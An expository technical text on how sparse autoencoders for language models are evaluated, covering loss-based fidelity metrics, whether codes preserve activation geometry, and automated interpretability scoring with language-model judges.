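To measure the effect on predictions, researchers run the language model up to the chosen layer, replace each activation with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They then compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The simplest measure is the increase in loss, called delta loss or delta LM loss. It equals $H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}$, where $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with reconstructions and $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the original model.

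Loss recovered puts this increase on a scale. It uses a third run, in which zeros replace the activations, with loss $H_0$:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Loss recovered is 1 for a perfect SAE and 0 for one that does no better than replacing the activations with zeros. For example, if the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.2, loss recovered is $(3.2-12)/(3-12) = 8.8/9$, or about 0.978.

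The score is close to perfect even though the SAE raises the loss by 0.2, from 3.0 to 3.2. With natural logarithms, this means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 18%. The score is high because replacing the activations with zeros damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction is a big improvement. An SAE that raised the loss to 3.9 would still score 90%, although it would cut this probability by more than half. A stronger baseline would give lower scores. For instance, if replacing the activations with their mean gave a loss of 5, the SAE with a loss of 3.2 would score 90% against that baseline.

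In 2024, Gao and colleagues raised this objection about their own largest SAE. When they replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions, loss recovered was 98.2%. They argued that it was more natural to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss, which was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The conversion also shows why the same increase in loss is more serious in a stronger model. Each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last, so a rise of 0.2 is equivalent to losing a larger share of a strong model's training computation than of a weak one's. The conversion requires models from the same family trained with different amounts of computation, which developers have and most outside researchers do not. The papers on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 report the plain increase in loss.

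Cross-entropy loss only takes account of the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens, $P$, with the distribution $Q$ that it produces after the replacement:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose the original model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to three tokens, of which the first is correct, and the model with the SAE gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss on this token is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, prefers KL divergence because a faithful reconstruction should preserve all the probabilities. Some readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that changes among the incorrect tokens may be noise that needs no explanation, whereas a lower probability for the correct token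 probably means that the SAE has lost something of interest. Which measure is better depends on whether the aim is to explain everything the model computes or mainly what makes it good at prediction.

### Why errors of equal size do unequal harm

Two reconstruction errors with the same MSE can affect the next layer differently. If the layer uses only the first number of a two-number activation, an error of $(0.5, 0)$ changes its input by 0.5, but an error of $(0, 0.5)$ has no effect. Real layers use many directions to different degrees, so the harm depends on the error's direction as well as its size.

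Gurnee tested whether SAE errors point in unusually harmful directions. He used SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. For 2 million tokens, he replaced each activation either with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Neither did errors building up over a passage, because when he replaced the activation at only one token, the reconstruction was still more than twice as harmful there as the random point. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

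Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that reducing MSE further might not make them more faithful. But the gap varied widely from token to token. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as the random points, and many did far more.

One commenter suggested almost the opposite interpretation, that a large gap could be a sign of success. The commenter reasoned that if an SAE has found the model's real features, its errors will lie along directions that later layers use, while a random vector is almost perpendicular to all of those directions and may be filtered out as noise. Others suspected that the comparison was unfair because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector puts most of its length in directions where they hardly vary.

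Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic errors. In one version, the random error had the direction of the difference between two other real activations. In another, they used the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is a combination of feature directions, so it is a fairer match for an SAE's errors. They also avoided a flaw in an earlier attempt, which had moved each activation towards another one. Doing that subtracts part of the original activation, which is especially harmful.

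As in the original result, SAE errors had a larger effect than errors in purely random directions, but most of the difference disappeared when the comparison used realistic directions. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the artificial errors had nearly the same effect. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says the effect disappears with a better baseline, which slightly overstates the evidence. Lee and Heimersheim report considerable variation between layers but do not explain it.

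The correction removes the reason for thinking that SAE errors are unusually damaging, but MSE is still a poor measure of damage, because the realistic errors did much more damage than random errors of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim also scaled the errors of different SAEs to equal lengths and found that, for ordinary SAEs, errors from those with a lower L0 did more damage. This might help explain why the Qwen3 SAEs with a higher L0 preserved predictions better despite similar explained variance, though the two experiments used different models.

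### Training on the model's output

If MSE is a poor guide to what the model needs, one option is to train SAEs without it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced the end-to-end SAEs mentioned earlier, which are trained on the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE, plus the usual sparsity penalty. They argued that an ordinary SAE may use much of its limited capacity on patterns in the data that account for variance but hardly affect what the model does.

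At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an end-to-end SAE increased the loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE with the same L0. To keep the increase to about 0.145, the end-to-end SAE needed 28 active latents per token, compared with 69 for the ordinary SAE. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not noticeably narrow the gap.

However, the end-to-end SAE reconstructed activations much worse at its own layer and at every later one. This suggests that the model was reaching similar predictions through different computations. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starts also learned quite different latents, so there seem to be many ways to match the output. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the SAE to explain the original computation.

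Braun and colleagues therefore tried a third version, which also penalises differences between the model's activations with and without the SAE at later layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation there after the replacement, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. One of these SAEs, with 37 active latents per token, raised the loss by 0.125, and its errors in later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE. Its latents were also similar across random seeds. Training either end-to-end version took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

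Braun and colleagues considered the worry that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They replied that a good explanation should explain more of the model's performance. This is a reasonable defence of the training method, but a low KL divergence is much weaker evidence that an SAE is good when the SAE was trained to produce it. The errors at later layers are more informative for the purely end-to-end version because its training ignores them, and it did badly on them.

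Lee and Heimersheim later tested all three kinds of SAE by adding single decoder directions to activations. At similar L0, the latents of the purely end-to-end SAE had the smallest effects, even though they were trained on the output. The latents of the version with later-layer terms had no more effect than those of an ordinary SAE. Oddly, when Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors of end-to-end SAEs, the predictions barely changed up to a length of about 50 and then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. Training on the output seems to have moved the errors into directions that have little effect on the predictions until the errors get large.

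### Longer texts and chat models

Researchers normally measure reconstruction and sparsity on the same kind of text that the SAE saw in training. He and colleagues also tested the Llama Scope SAEs, which were trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. L0 can vary because He and colleagues replace the TopK rule after training with a fixed threshold, which doesn't fix the number of active latents. The SAEs therefore did modestly worse on both reconstruction and sparsity. By contrast, Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs failed to generalise to contexts longer than those they were trained on.

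In the other test, He and colleagues took SAEs trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, inserted them into Meta's instruction-tuned version, and tested them on about 4,000 real chat histories. Neither L0 nor the increase in loss was significantly worse than in the base model, except at the last layer. At layer 15, one of the larger SAEs raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the instruction-tuned one.

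He et al. think the increase is smaller because the chat tasks are less sensitive to the SAE's errors. It would be odd for an SAE to suit another model better than the one it was trained on. If He et al. are right, the smaller increase does not show that the reconstructions are more accurate, and a researcher would also need the reconstruction error to know whether the SAE still represents the chat model's activations well.

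### What a good score leaves open

A small increase in loss at a low L0 means that a few dozen latents per token preserve most of what the later layers need to predict ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good sparsity-fidelity curve as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

Reconstruction metrics are averages, so they can hide rare failures. If an SAE failed completely on one token in 10,000 and raised the loss there by 5, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005. An SAE could lose a rare topic without visibly changing its score, and that topic might be the one a researcher wants to study. Average error also does not show whether activations that were close together remain close after encoding.

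An SAE can reconstruct activations well before training has settled on a particular set of latents. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries of SAEs trained from different random starts were still no more alike than random dictionaries. They kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 epochs. Stopping training when the error levelled off would have produced an SAE with an excellent reconstruction score but largely arbitrary decoder directions.

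SAEs can get good reconstruction scores even when the language model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs for randomly initialised models score similarly to SAEs for trained models. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned, let alone anything a person could interpret.

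## Does a sparse autoencoder keep the geometry of the original activations?

Reconstruction error compares each activation with its own reconstruction but doesn't measure the relations between activations. Those relations can reflect something the language model has learned about words, such as when it places "Tuesday" close to "Wednesday" and far from "copper". To study whether an SAE keeps this geometry, some researchers measure the distances between reconstructions, while others measure the distances between codes or the angles between decoder directions.

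One equation connects them. Take two activations $x$ and $y$ with codes $z$ and $w$. Leaving out the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, the dot product of their reconstructions is

$$(\hat{x}-b_{\text{dec}})\cdot(\hat{y}-b_{\text{dec}}) = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, w_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The left side describes the geometry of the reconstructions. On the right, $z_i w_j$ is a product of entries from the two codes, and $v_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two unit-length decoder directions. If all decoder directions were perpendicular to each other, only the terms with $i=j$ would remain, and the codes and reconstructions would have the same geometry. But an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its decoder directions can't all be perpendicular.

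A low reconstruction error keeps the distances between reconstructions close to those between the original activations. If two reconstructions each lie within ε of their activations, the distance between the reconstructions differs from the original distance by at most 2ε. A change of 2ε is small relative to the distance between activations that are far apart, but it can change which of an activation's close neighbours is nearest. A low reconstruction error puts no such limit on distances between codes.

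### One latent per data point

Gao and colleagues' lookup table, a dictionary with a latent for every possible activation, shows how much the codes can differ from the activations. Suppose the data consist of three activations, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the SAE has three latents whose decoder directions are these points. Each activation then needs only one latent, with value 1, so the codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The reconstruction error is zero, and L0 is 1.

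| Pair of points | Cosine of activations | Cosine of reconstructions | Cosine of codes | Cosine of decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Second and third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| First and third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction scores are perfect, but every code is equally far from every other, so the codes don't preserve the fact that the second point is closer to the first than to the third. An ordinary encoder, such as that of a TopK SAE with k = 1, can produce this result if its templates equal the decoder directions, because each point projects most strongly onto its own direction.

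The three points would seem unrelated to someone who looked only at which latents are active, but their similarity is still present in the angles between decoder directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry, and that the real issue is whether it organises the geometry usefully. The three points fit this view if "preserve" means only that the decoder can restore the distances between them.

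Real dictionaries are much smaller than this, but feature splitting has some of the same effect. Once commas and full stops have separate latents, their codes may have nothing in common, even though the latents' decoder directions are similar.

### Measuring whether neighbours stay neighbours

To compare activations with codes, researchers need a measure that works for vectors of different lengths. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 for comparing neural networks, compares two tables of similarities. Let $\phi_i$ be the activation for input $i$ and $\psi_i$ its code, each after subtracting the mean of its set. With $K_{ij} = \phi_i\cdot\phi_j$ and $L_{ij} = \psi_i\cdot\psi_j$,

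$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional, and rotating or rescaling either set does not change it. It covers all pairs, including each point with itself, so it is a poor test of neighbourhoods in small samples. For the three points above, CKA is about 0.74 even though the codes have lost all the neighbourhoods. For the same kind of code on thousands of points, it would fall towards zero.

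The nearest-neighbour version, CKNNA, which Huh and colleagues introduced in 2024, counts only pairs that are close in both sets:

$$A(K,L) = \sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_{ij}\,K_{ij}L_{ij}, \qquad \text{CKNNA} = \frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$ in both sets, and 0 otherwise. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) prints the CKA denominator instead, which sums over all pairs. With that denominator, even two identical sets would score below 1, and the paper's reported scores of about 0.8 would be very hard to reach with ten neighbours among 10,000 points. The paper probably restricts both the numerator and the denominator to neighbours when computing its scores.

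Zaigrajew and colleagues applied CKNNA to SAE codes for CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space, so the results may not carry over to language models. Their hierarchical SAE is related to the Matryoshka SAE. During training, it reconstructs each image from the 64 most active latents, then from 128, and so on up to all 6,144. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors, which one version weights equally and the other weights more heavily at the sparser levels.

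| SAE with 6,144 latents, tested on ImageNet photographs | Variance unexplained | CKNNA |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weaker sparsity penalty | 0.002 | 0.822 |
| ReLU, stronger sparsity penalty | 0.004 | 0.781 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 0.172 | 0.762 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 0.011 | 0.874 |
| Hierarchical, equal weights | 0.002 | 0.848 |
| Hierarchical, more weight on sparser levels | 0.007 | 0.809 |

The two columns rank the SAEs differently. The TopK SAE with k = 256 left more than five times as much variance unexplained as the ReLU SAE with the weaker penalty, but it had the highest CKNNA. When Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the equal-weights SAE on captions instead of images, its CKNNA on images rose from 0.848 to 0.877, while the unexplained variance rose from 0.002 to 0.015. Neither version of the hierarchical SAE matched the CKNNA of the better TopK SAE, so they are only partly right to present neighbourhood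 alignment as a strength of the hierarchical design.

The hierarchical SAEs are also not very sparse. Even in the version that favours sparser levels, about 17% of latents are active on an average image. That is roughly 1,050 latents for a vector of 768 numbers, and with so many latents accurate reconstruction is easy. (The true number may be lower, because the paper also reports 5% active latents for the TopK SAE with k = 64, where the design allows 1%.)

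An SAE can have a high CKNNA without any training. Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs on CLIP's vectors for photographs of birds and of everyday scenes, and an untrained TopK SAE scored higher than the trained ones. Random codes scored lower. The untrained SAE probably scored well because its encoder compares each activation with many random templates, and random projections roughly preserve angles. CKNNA can therefore detect a code that doesn't preserve which activations are close together, but it cannot show that the SAE has learned anything.

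### Clusters and rankings of text

There is less evidence on codes for language models. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared activations with codes in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, using prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements. They compressed both sets of vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours together, and grouped each set into clusters.

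They then shifted, scaled and rotated one set of cluster centres to fit the other as closely as possible, a procedure called Procrustes analysis. The remaining mismatch, called the disparity, is zero if the two arrangements have the same shape. The disparity was 0.15 to 0.30 for weekdays, 0.40 to 0.61 for months and 0.53 to 0.63 for chemical elements.

So encoding seems to rearrange the clusters, but it is hard to say by how much. UMAP also distorts distances, and the disparity includes those distortions as well as the SAE's. The values for weekdays may be low mainly because there were only six to nine clusters, compared with 22 to 27 for elements. In 50 dimensions, it is much easier to rotate a few points into place than two dozen.

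Sun and colleagues also moved the clusters of codes and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell as the clusters moved apart, with correlations between −0.89 and −0.97 in the three models. They concluded that greater separation causes better reconstruction, but they chose the direction of each move partly to reduce the error. If shrinkage had made the latent values too small, for example, enlarging them would both reduce the error and spread out the clusters. A better test would move the clusters apart without using the error to choose the direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest step moved the weekday clusters further apart than the step before it, but the error rose slightly.

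Search offers a more practical test because its rankings depend on which vectors are close together. In dense retrieval, a text encoder turns each query and passage into a single vector, and the system returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on such vectors for 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. They then repeated the searches using the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original vectors.

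The overall order of the results changed little. The rank correlation between the two lists was about 0.93 with an average of 32 active latents and 0.96 with 128. The top of the list changed more. Park and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant passage is in first place, ½ if it is in second, and so on, with no points after tenth place. The average fell from 0.411 to 0.328 with 32 latents and to 0.371 with 128. The 2ε limit would lead us to expect this, since the best few passages differ only slightly in their similarity to the query.

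Park and colleagues also searched with the codes directly, scoring each passage by the latents it shares with the query. This scored 0.368 with about 65 active latents per passage, compared with 0.347 for reconstructions from 64 latents. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, scored 0.183. These results suggest that related passages share latents, so the codes keep much of the neighbourhood structure, unlike the lookup table's codes. However, the formula for scoring shared latents gives rare ones extra weight and limits the influence of very large values, which may explain the advantage over reconstructions.

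### Curved families of features

Some concepts vary continuously or in a cycle, and language models seem to represent them along curves or surfaces instead of single directions. Interpretability researchers loosely call these shapes manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues found manifolds for temperature, age, colour and other concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a loop.

An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the interpretability company where most of Bhalla's co-authors work, gives a plain account of them:

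- In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and their values give the position, like coordinates on a map.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own patch and the patches hardly overlap, as in the dictionary with one latent per point.
- Dilution is intermediate, with many latents covering partly overlapping regions of different sizes.

Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data made from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each data point was a sum of a few shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes most compactly when k was about 4. A smaller k shattered the shapes, and a larger k diluted them.

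Goodfire trained five kinds of SAE for Llama and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If the SAEs had captured the manifolds compactly, the explained variance would have levelled off once the number of latents matched the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. It levelled off much later, which indicates dilution. For years, some latents fired once every ten years, according to the last digit, and others fired according to the decade. For temperature, Goodfire describes one latent for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

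The geometry of the codes also depends on the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. A TopK SAE separates concepts by angle and uses the same number of latents for every concept. In an artificial dataset with clusters of dimension 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

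In a two-dimensional test, Hindupur and colleagues compared the codes of different data points by cosine similarity. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs gave similar codes to points from three different clusters, and a TopK SAE mixed pairs of clusters. Their alternative, SpaDE, has latents that respond to the distance from a learned reference point instead of to a projection. It separated the clusters almost perfectly but split one in two. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, all the SAEs gave clearly different codes to different parts of speech. The failures in two dimensions may therefore be less common in real activations, which have many more dimensions.

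### What similar decoder directions reveal

A high cosine similarity between two decoder directions can indicate duplicate latents, but it can also occur when the latents represent different, related things. Latents for commas and full stops may share a component for punctuation in general, and latents for neighbouring parts of a manifold tend to point in similar directions. Removing one latent from such a pair would lose a real distinction, so a researcher also needs to check when each one fires.

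A low average cosine between decoder directions is weak evidence that an SAE has few duplicate latents. Zaigrajew and colleagues report the mean over all pairs, which was 0.002 or 0.003 for every SAE in the table above. With 6,144 latents, there are almost 19 million pairs. If every latent had one exact duplicate, only 3,072 of those pairs would be duplicates, and their cosines of 1 would raise the mean by less than 0.0002. Each latent's highest cosine with any other latent is a better test for duplicates.

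Even that test misses redundancy among larger groups. A direction that is an equal mixture of 16 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.25 with each of them, although the 16 together can reproduce it exactly. A redundant latent may still be useful, because representing a common combination with one latent lowers L0.

Decoder similarity also fails to identify latents that belong to the same manifold. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero, and each has its own latent. The decoder directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.62, but those for Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, so they point in nearly opposite directions.

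Bhalla and colleagues tested this on nine Llama latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Decoder similarity did not recover the three groups. How often latents fire together did, and so did a statistical model borrowed from physics, the Ising model:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires overall. After controlling for the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign can indicate that two latents share a manifold, because latents that cover separate parts of the same manifold exclude each other. The test included only nine latents, but the same method also found an unexpected manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific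 measurements.

### When a code should lose the geometry

Some of the geometry in an activation is a side effect of superposition, and a good code should remove it. In the earlier example of three features 120° apart in two dimensions, two activations that each contain a different single feature have a cosine of −0.5. The cosine is negative because the model had to fit three directions into a plane, not because the features are opposites. A code with one latent per feature improves on this by giving these activations a cosine of 0. Hindupur and colleagues likewise treated codes as better when they kept mutually exclusive concepts apart.

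For temperature, by contrast, the activations for 20 and 21 degrees are close because their meanings are close, so a code that treats them as unrelated loses something the model represents. Bhalla and colleagues found some evidence that the model uses this kind of geometry. When they gradually moved activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually.

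The loss of geometry does little harm if the researcher only puts reconstructions back into the model, because the decoder restores the distances. It matters to someone who searches or clusters by codes, or who interprets latents one at a time and finds a "cold weather" latent and an "extreme heat" latent with no sign that they lie on one scale. CKNNA also has no obvious target value, because a code with a perfect score would have kept the accidental neighbours that superposition creates along with the meaningful ones. A lower score does not show which neighbours the SAE has lost.

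## How is the interpretability of a latent scored?

Researchers can't tell from geometry what a latent responds to. They can read the passages on which a single latent fires and form an opinion, but they can't do this for all 65,000 latents of a large SAE. Instead, they usually use automated interpretability, in which a language model acts as the judge.

### A description and a judge

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues run this test on 1,000 latents per SAE, leaving out dead ones. It has four steps:

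1. The SAE encodes 2 million tokens of ordinary text, cut into passages of 128 tokens, to find where each latent fires.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads passages on which the latent fires, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and writes a description. Some of these passages have the highest latent values, and the rest come from a random draw that favours high values.
3. A judge, also GPT-4o mini, receives the description and 14 unlabelled passages in random order. Two have the highest values, two come from the weighted draw and ten are random. The judge predicts which of them make the latent fire.
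4. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions.

This is a faster version of a method that OpenAI introduced in 2023 for single neurons. GPT-4 predicted the neuron's value on every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, which SAEBench largely follows, the judge decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones the latent fires on. According to an overview by Zhang and Wang, scoring five examples takes about 4 seconds with either method, compared with 74 seconds with OpenAI's.

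Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, but its description is just "Socrates". The test set has five passages on which the latent fires, four about Socrates and one about Los Angeles, and five random passages on which it doesn't. The judge gets only the Los Angeles passage wrong, so the score is 0.9, even though the description misses one of the latent's two unrelated meanings.

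Much of that 0.9 comes from correct answers on the random passages. A judge that always answered "no" would score 0.5 here, and about 0.71 on SAEBench's mix of four firing passages and ten random ones. On the same mix, a judge that missed only one Los Angeles passage would score 0.93. If the Los Angeles passages produce lower latent values than the Socrates passages, SAEBench's sampling may well leave them out, and the score would then be 1. Recall, the share of firing passages that the judge identifies, is a little more informative, at 0.8 in the original example.

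A better description, "Socrates or Los Angeles", would also score 1 and hide the problem completely. The test measures whether a description predicts firing, regardless of how many concepts it contains.

Zhang and Wang use the same latent to raise a different objection. If the latent fires on only 0.01% of tokens, a uniform random sample will probably contain neither Socrates nor Los Angeles, and any description that leads the judge to answer "no" every time will look perfect. Uniform sampling does have this problem, but SAEBench avoids it by always including passages on which the latent fires. Zhang and Wang say that EleutherAI's detection method does too.

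### Scoring without a description

A low score may also mean either that the latent is meaningless or that the description is bad. The number of examples, the prompt and the length of the description can affect the result. Paulo and Belrose (2026) therefore leave out the description in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if its meaning doesn't fit into a sentence.

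Their main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to find the one that doesn't activate the latent. This intruder comes from passages that activate other latents, and random tokens in it are highlighted so that a lack of highlighting doesn't give it away. The other four all come from the same decile of the latent's values, for example the strongest tenth. The score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles, and guessing would give 20%.

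Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges themselves, testing 105 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% in the strongest decile. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83. Llama 3.1 8B was much worse at the task, and its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.52.

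Paulo and Belrose also tried example embedding scoring, which takes less compute because it uses a small text-embedding model instead of a large language model. The embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the score measures whether passages that activate the latent are closer to each other than to passages that don't. Paulo and Belrose compared both methods and the two older ones with the human intruder scores.

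| Method | Needs a description | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, fine-tuned model | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, model without fine-tuning | No | 0.42 |

The first three methods are too close to rank with about 105 latents, although the paper concludes by ranking intruder detection above example embedding. Fuzzing did as well as either of them, so descriptions don't seem to be the main problem. Detection, the method most similar to SAEBench's test, did much worse, possibly because it tests whole passages, while fuzzing and the human task both highlight particular tokens. The comparison may also be unfair to detection because the humans performed an intruder task rather than judging descriptions.

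The Socrates latent would still score fairly well on intruder detection. Suppose that, at every activation strength, a fifth of the passages it fires on are about Los Angeles. When the judge sees three passages about Socrates, one about Los Angeles and an intruder, it has to guess which of the last two is the intruder. An otherwise perfect judge would find the intruder about 78% of the time. If the Los Angeles passages instead made up exactly the weakest fifth of the latent's activations, no decile would mix the two meanings, and the judge could score 100%.

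A variant of the test could detect this second case. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different activation decile. When four passages came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't both have a single meaning and represent something that is either present or absent. But with four weak passages and one strong one, accuracy was no better than chance and fell as low as 13%. If a latent measured the degree of one thing, the odd passage should have been about equally easy to find in both arrangements.

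Scores based on embeddings also depend on the embedding model. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows this for image models, using an existing score that measures how similar the embeddings of a latent's activating images are. The score was consistently higher with CLIP embeddings than with those from DINOv3, a purely visual model. CLIP embeddings are all fairly similar to begin with: their average cosine similarity is 0.52, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3.

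Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, uses the SAE's own code. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of latents active on two images, the overlap between them is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A latent's score is the average overlap over pairs of images that activate it. A latent for wings should score well, because images with wings also tend to activate latents for beaks and feathers. The method needs no labels and no embedding model, but it depends on the quality of the other latents. If the SAE has split "beak" into a dozen narrower latents, two pictures of birds may share very few of them.

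### Scores that use labelled concepts

Other researchers start from known concepts. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which combines three measurements for a labelled concept such as toxicity. The first, called capacity, is how well a classifier can detect the concept from the single best latent. For the second, they remove that latent and retrain the classifier. If accuracy falls sharply, no other latent carried the same information. For the third, they add further latents one by one. If accuracy hardly improves, the best latent contained most of the code's information about the concept.

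A high score therefore requires a concept to be concentrated in one latent, which is useful for detecting or suppressing toxicity. But a one-to-one match also requires the latent to respond only to that concept, and the score doesn't reliably measure this. The Socrates latent could be the only latent for Socrates and still fire on Los Angeles, and the score would drop only if the labelled texts mentioned Los Angeles often enough to cause classification errors.

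*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2026) examines how strongly a latent fires for each concept. It first uses a cruder measure, which takes the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average value for each concept and counts how many the concepts share. For parts of speech, about 38% of these top neurons were shared in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 18% of the top latents in an SAE with 16,000 latents. But this measure counts every shared latent equally, even one that fires weakly for nouns and strongly for verbs.

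Their concept separability score compares whole distributions. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a latent's values on text with concept $i$, out of $k$ concepts, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions. With $H$ for entropy in bits, the latent's score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the square root turns it into a distance. $D$ is 0 if the latent has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The SAE's score is the average over its latents.

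On a dataset of news topics, the score was 0.366 for Gemma's neurons, 0.650 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.709 for one with 65,000. The gain was smallest on a dataset of emotions, where the three scores were 0.322, 0.431 and 0.446.

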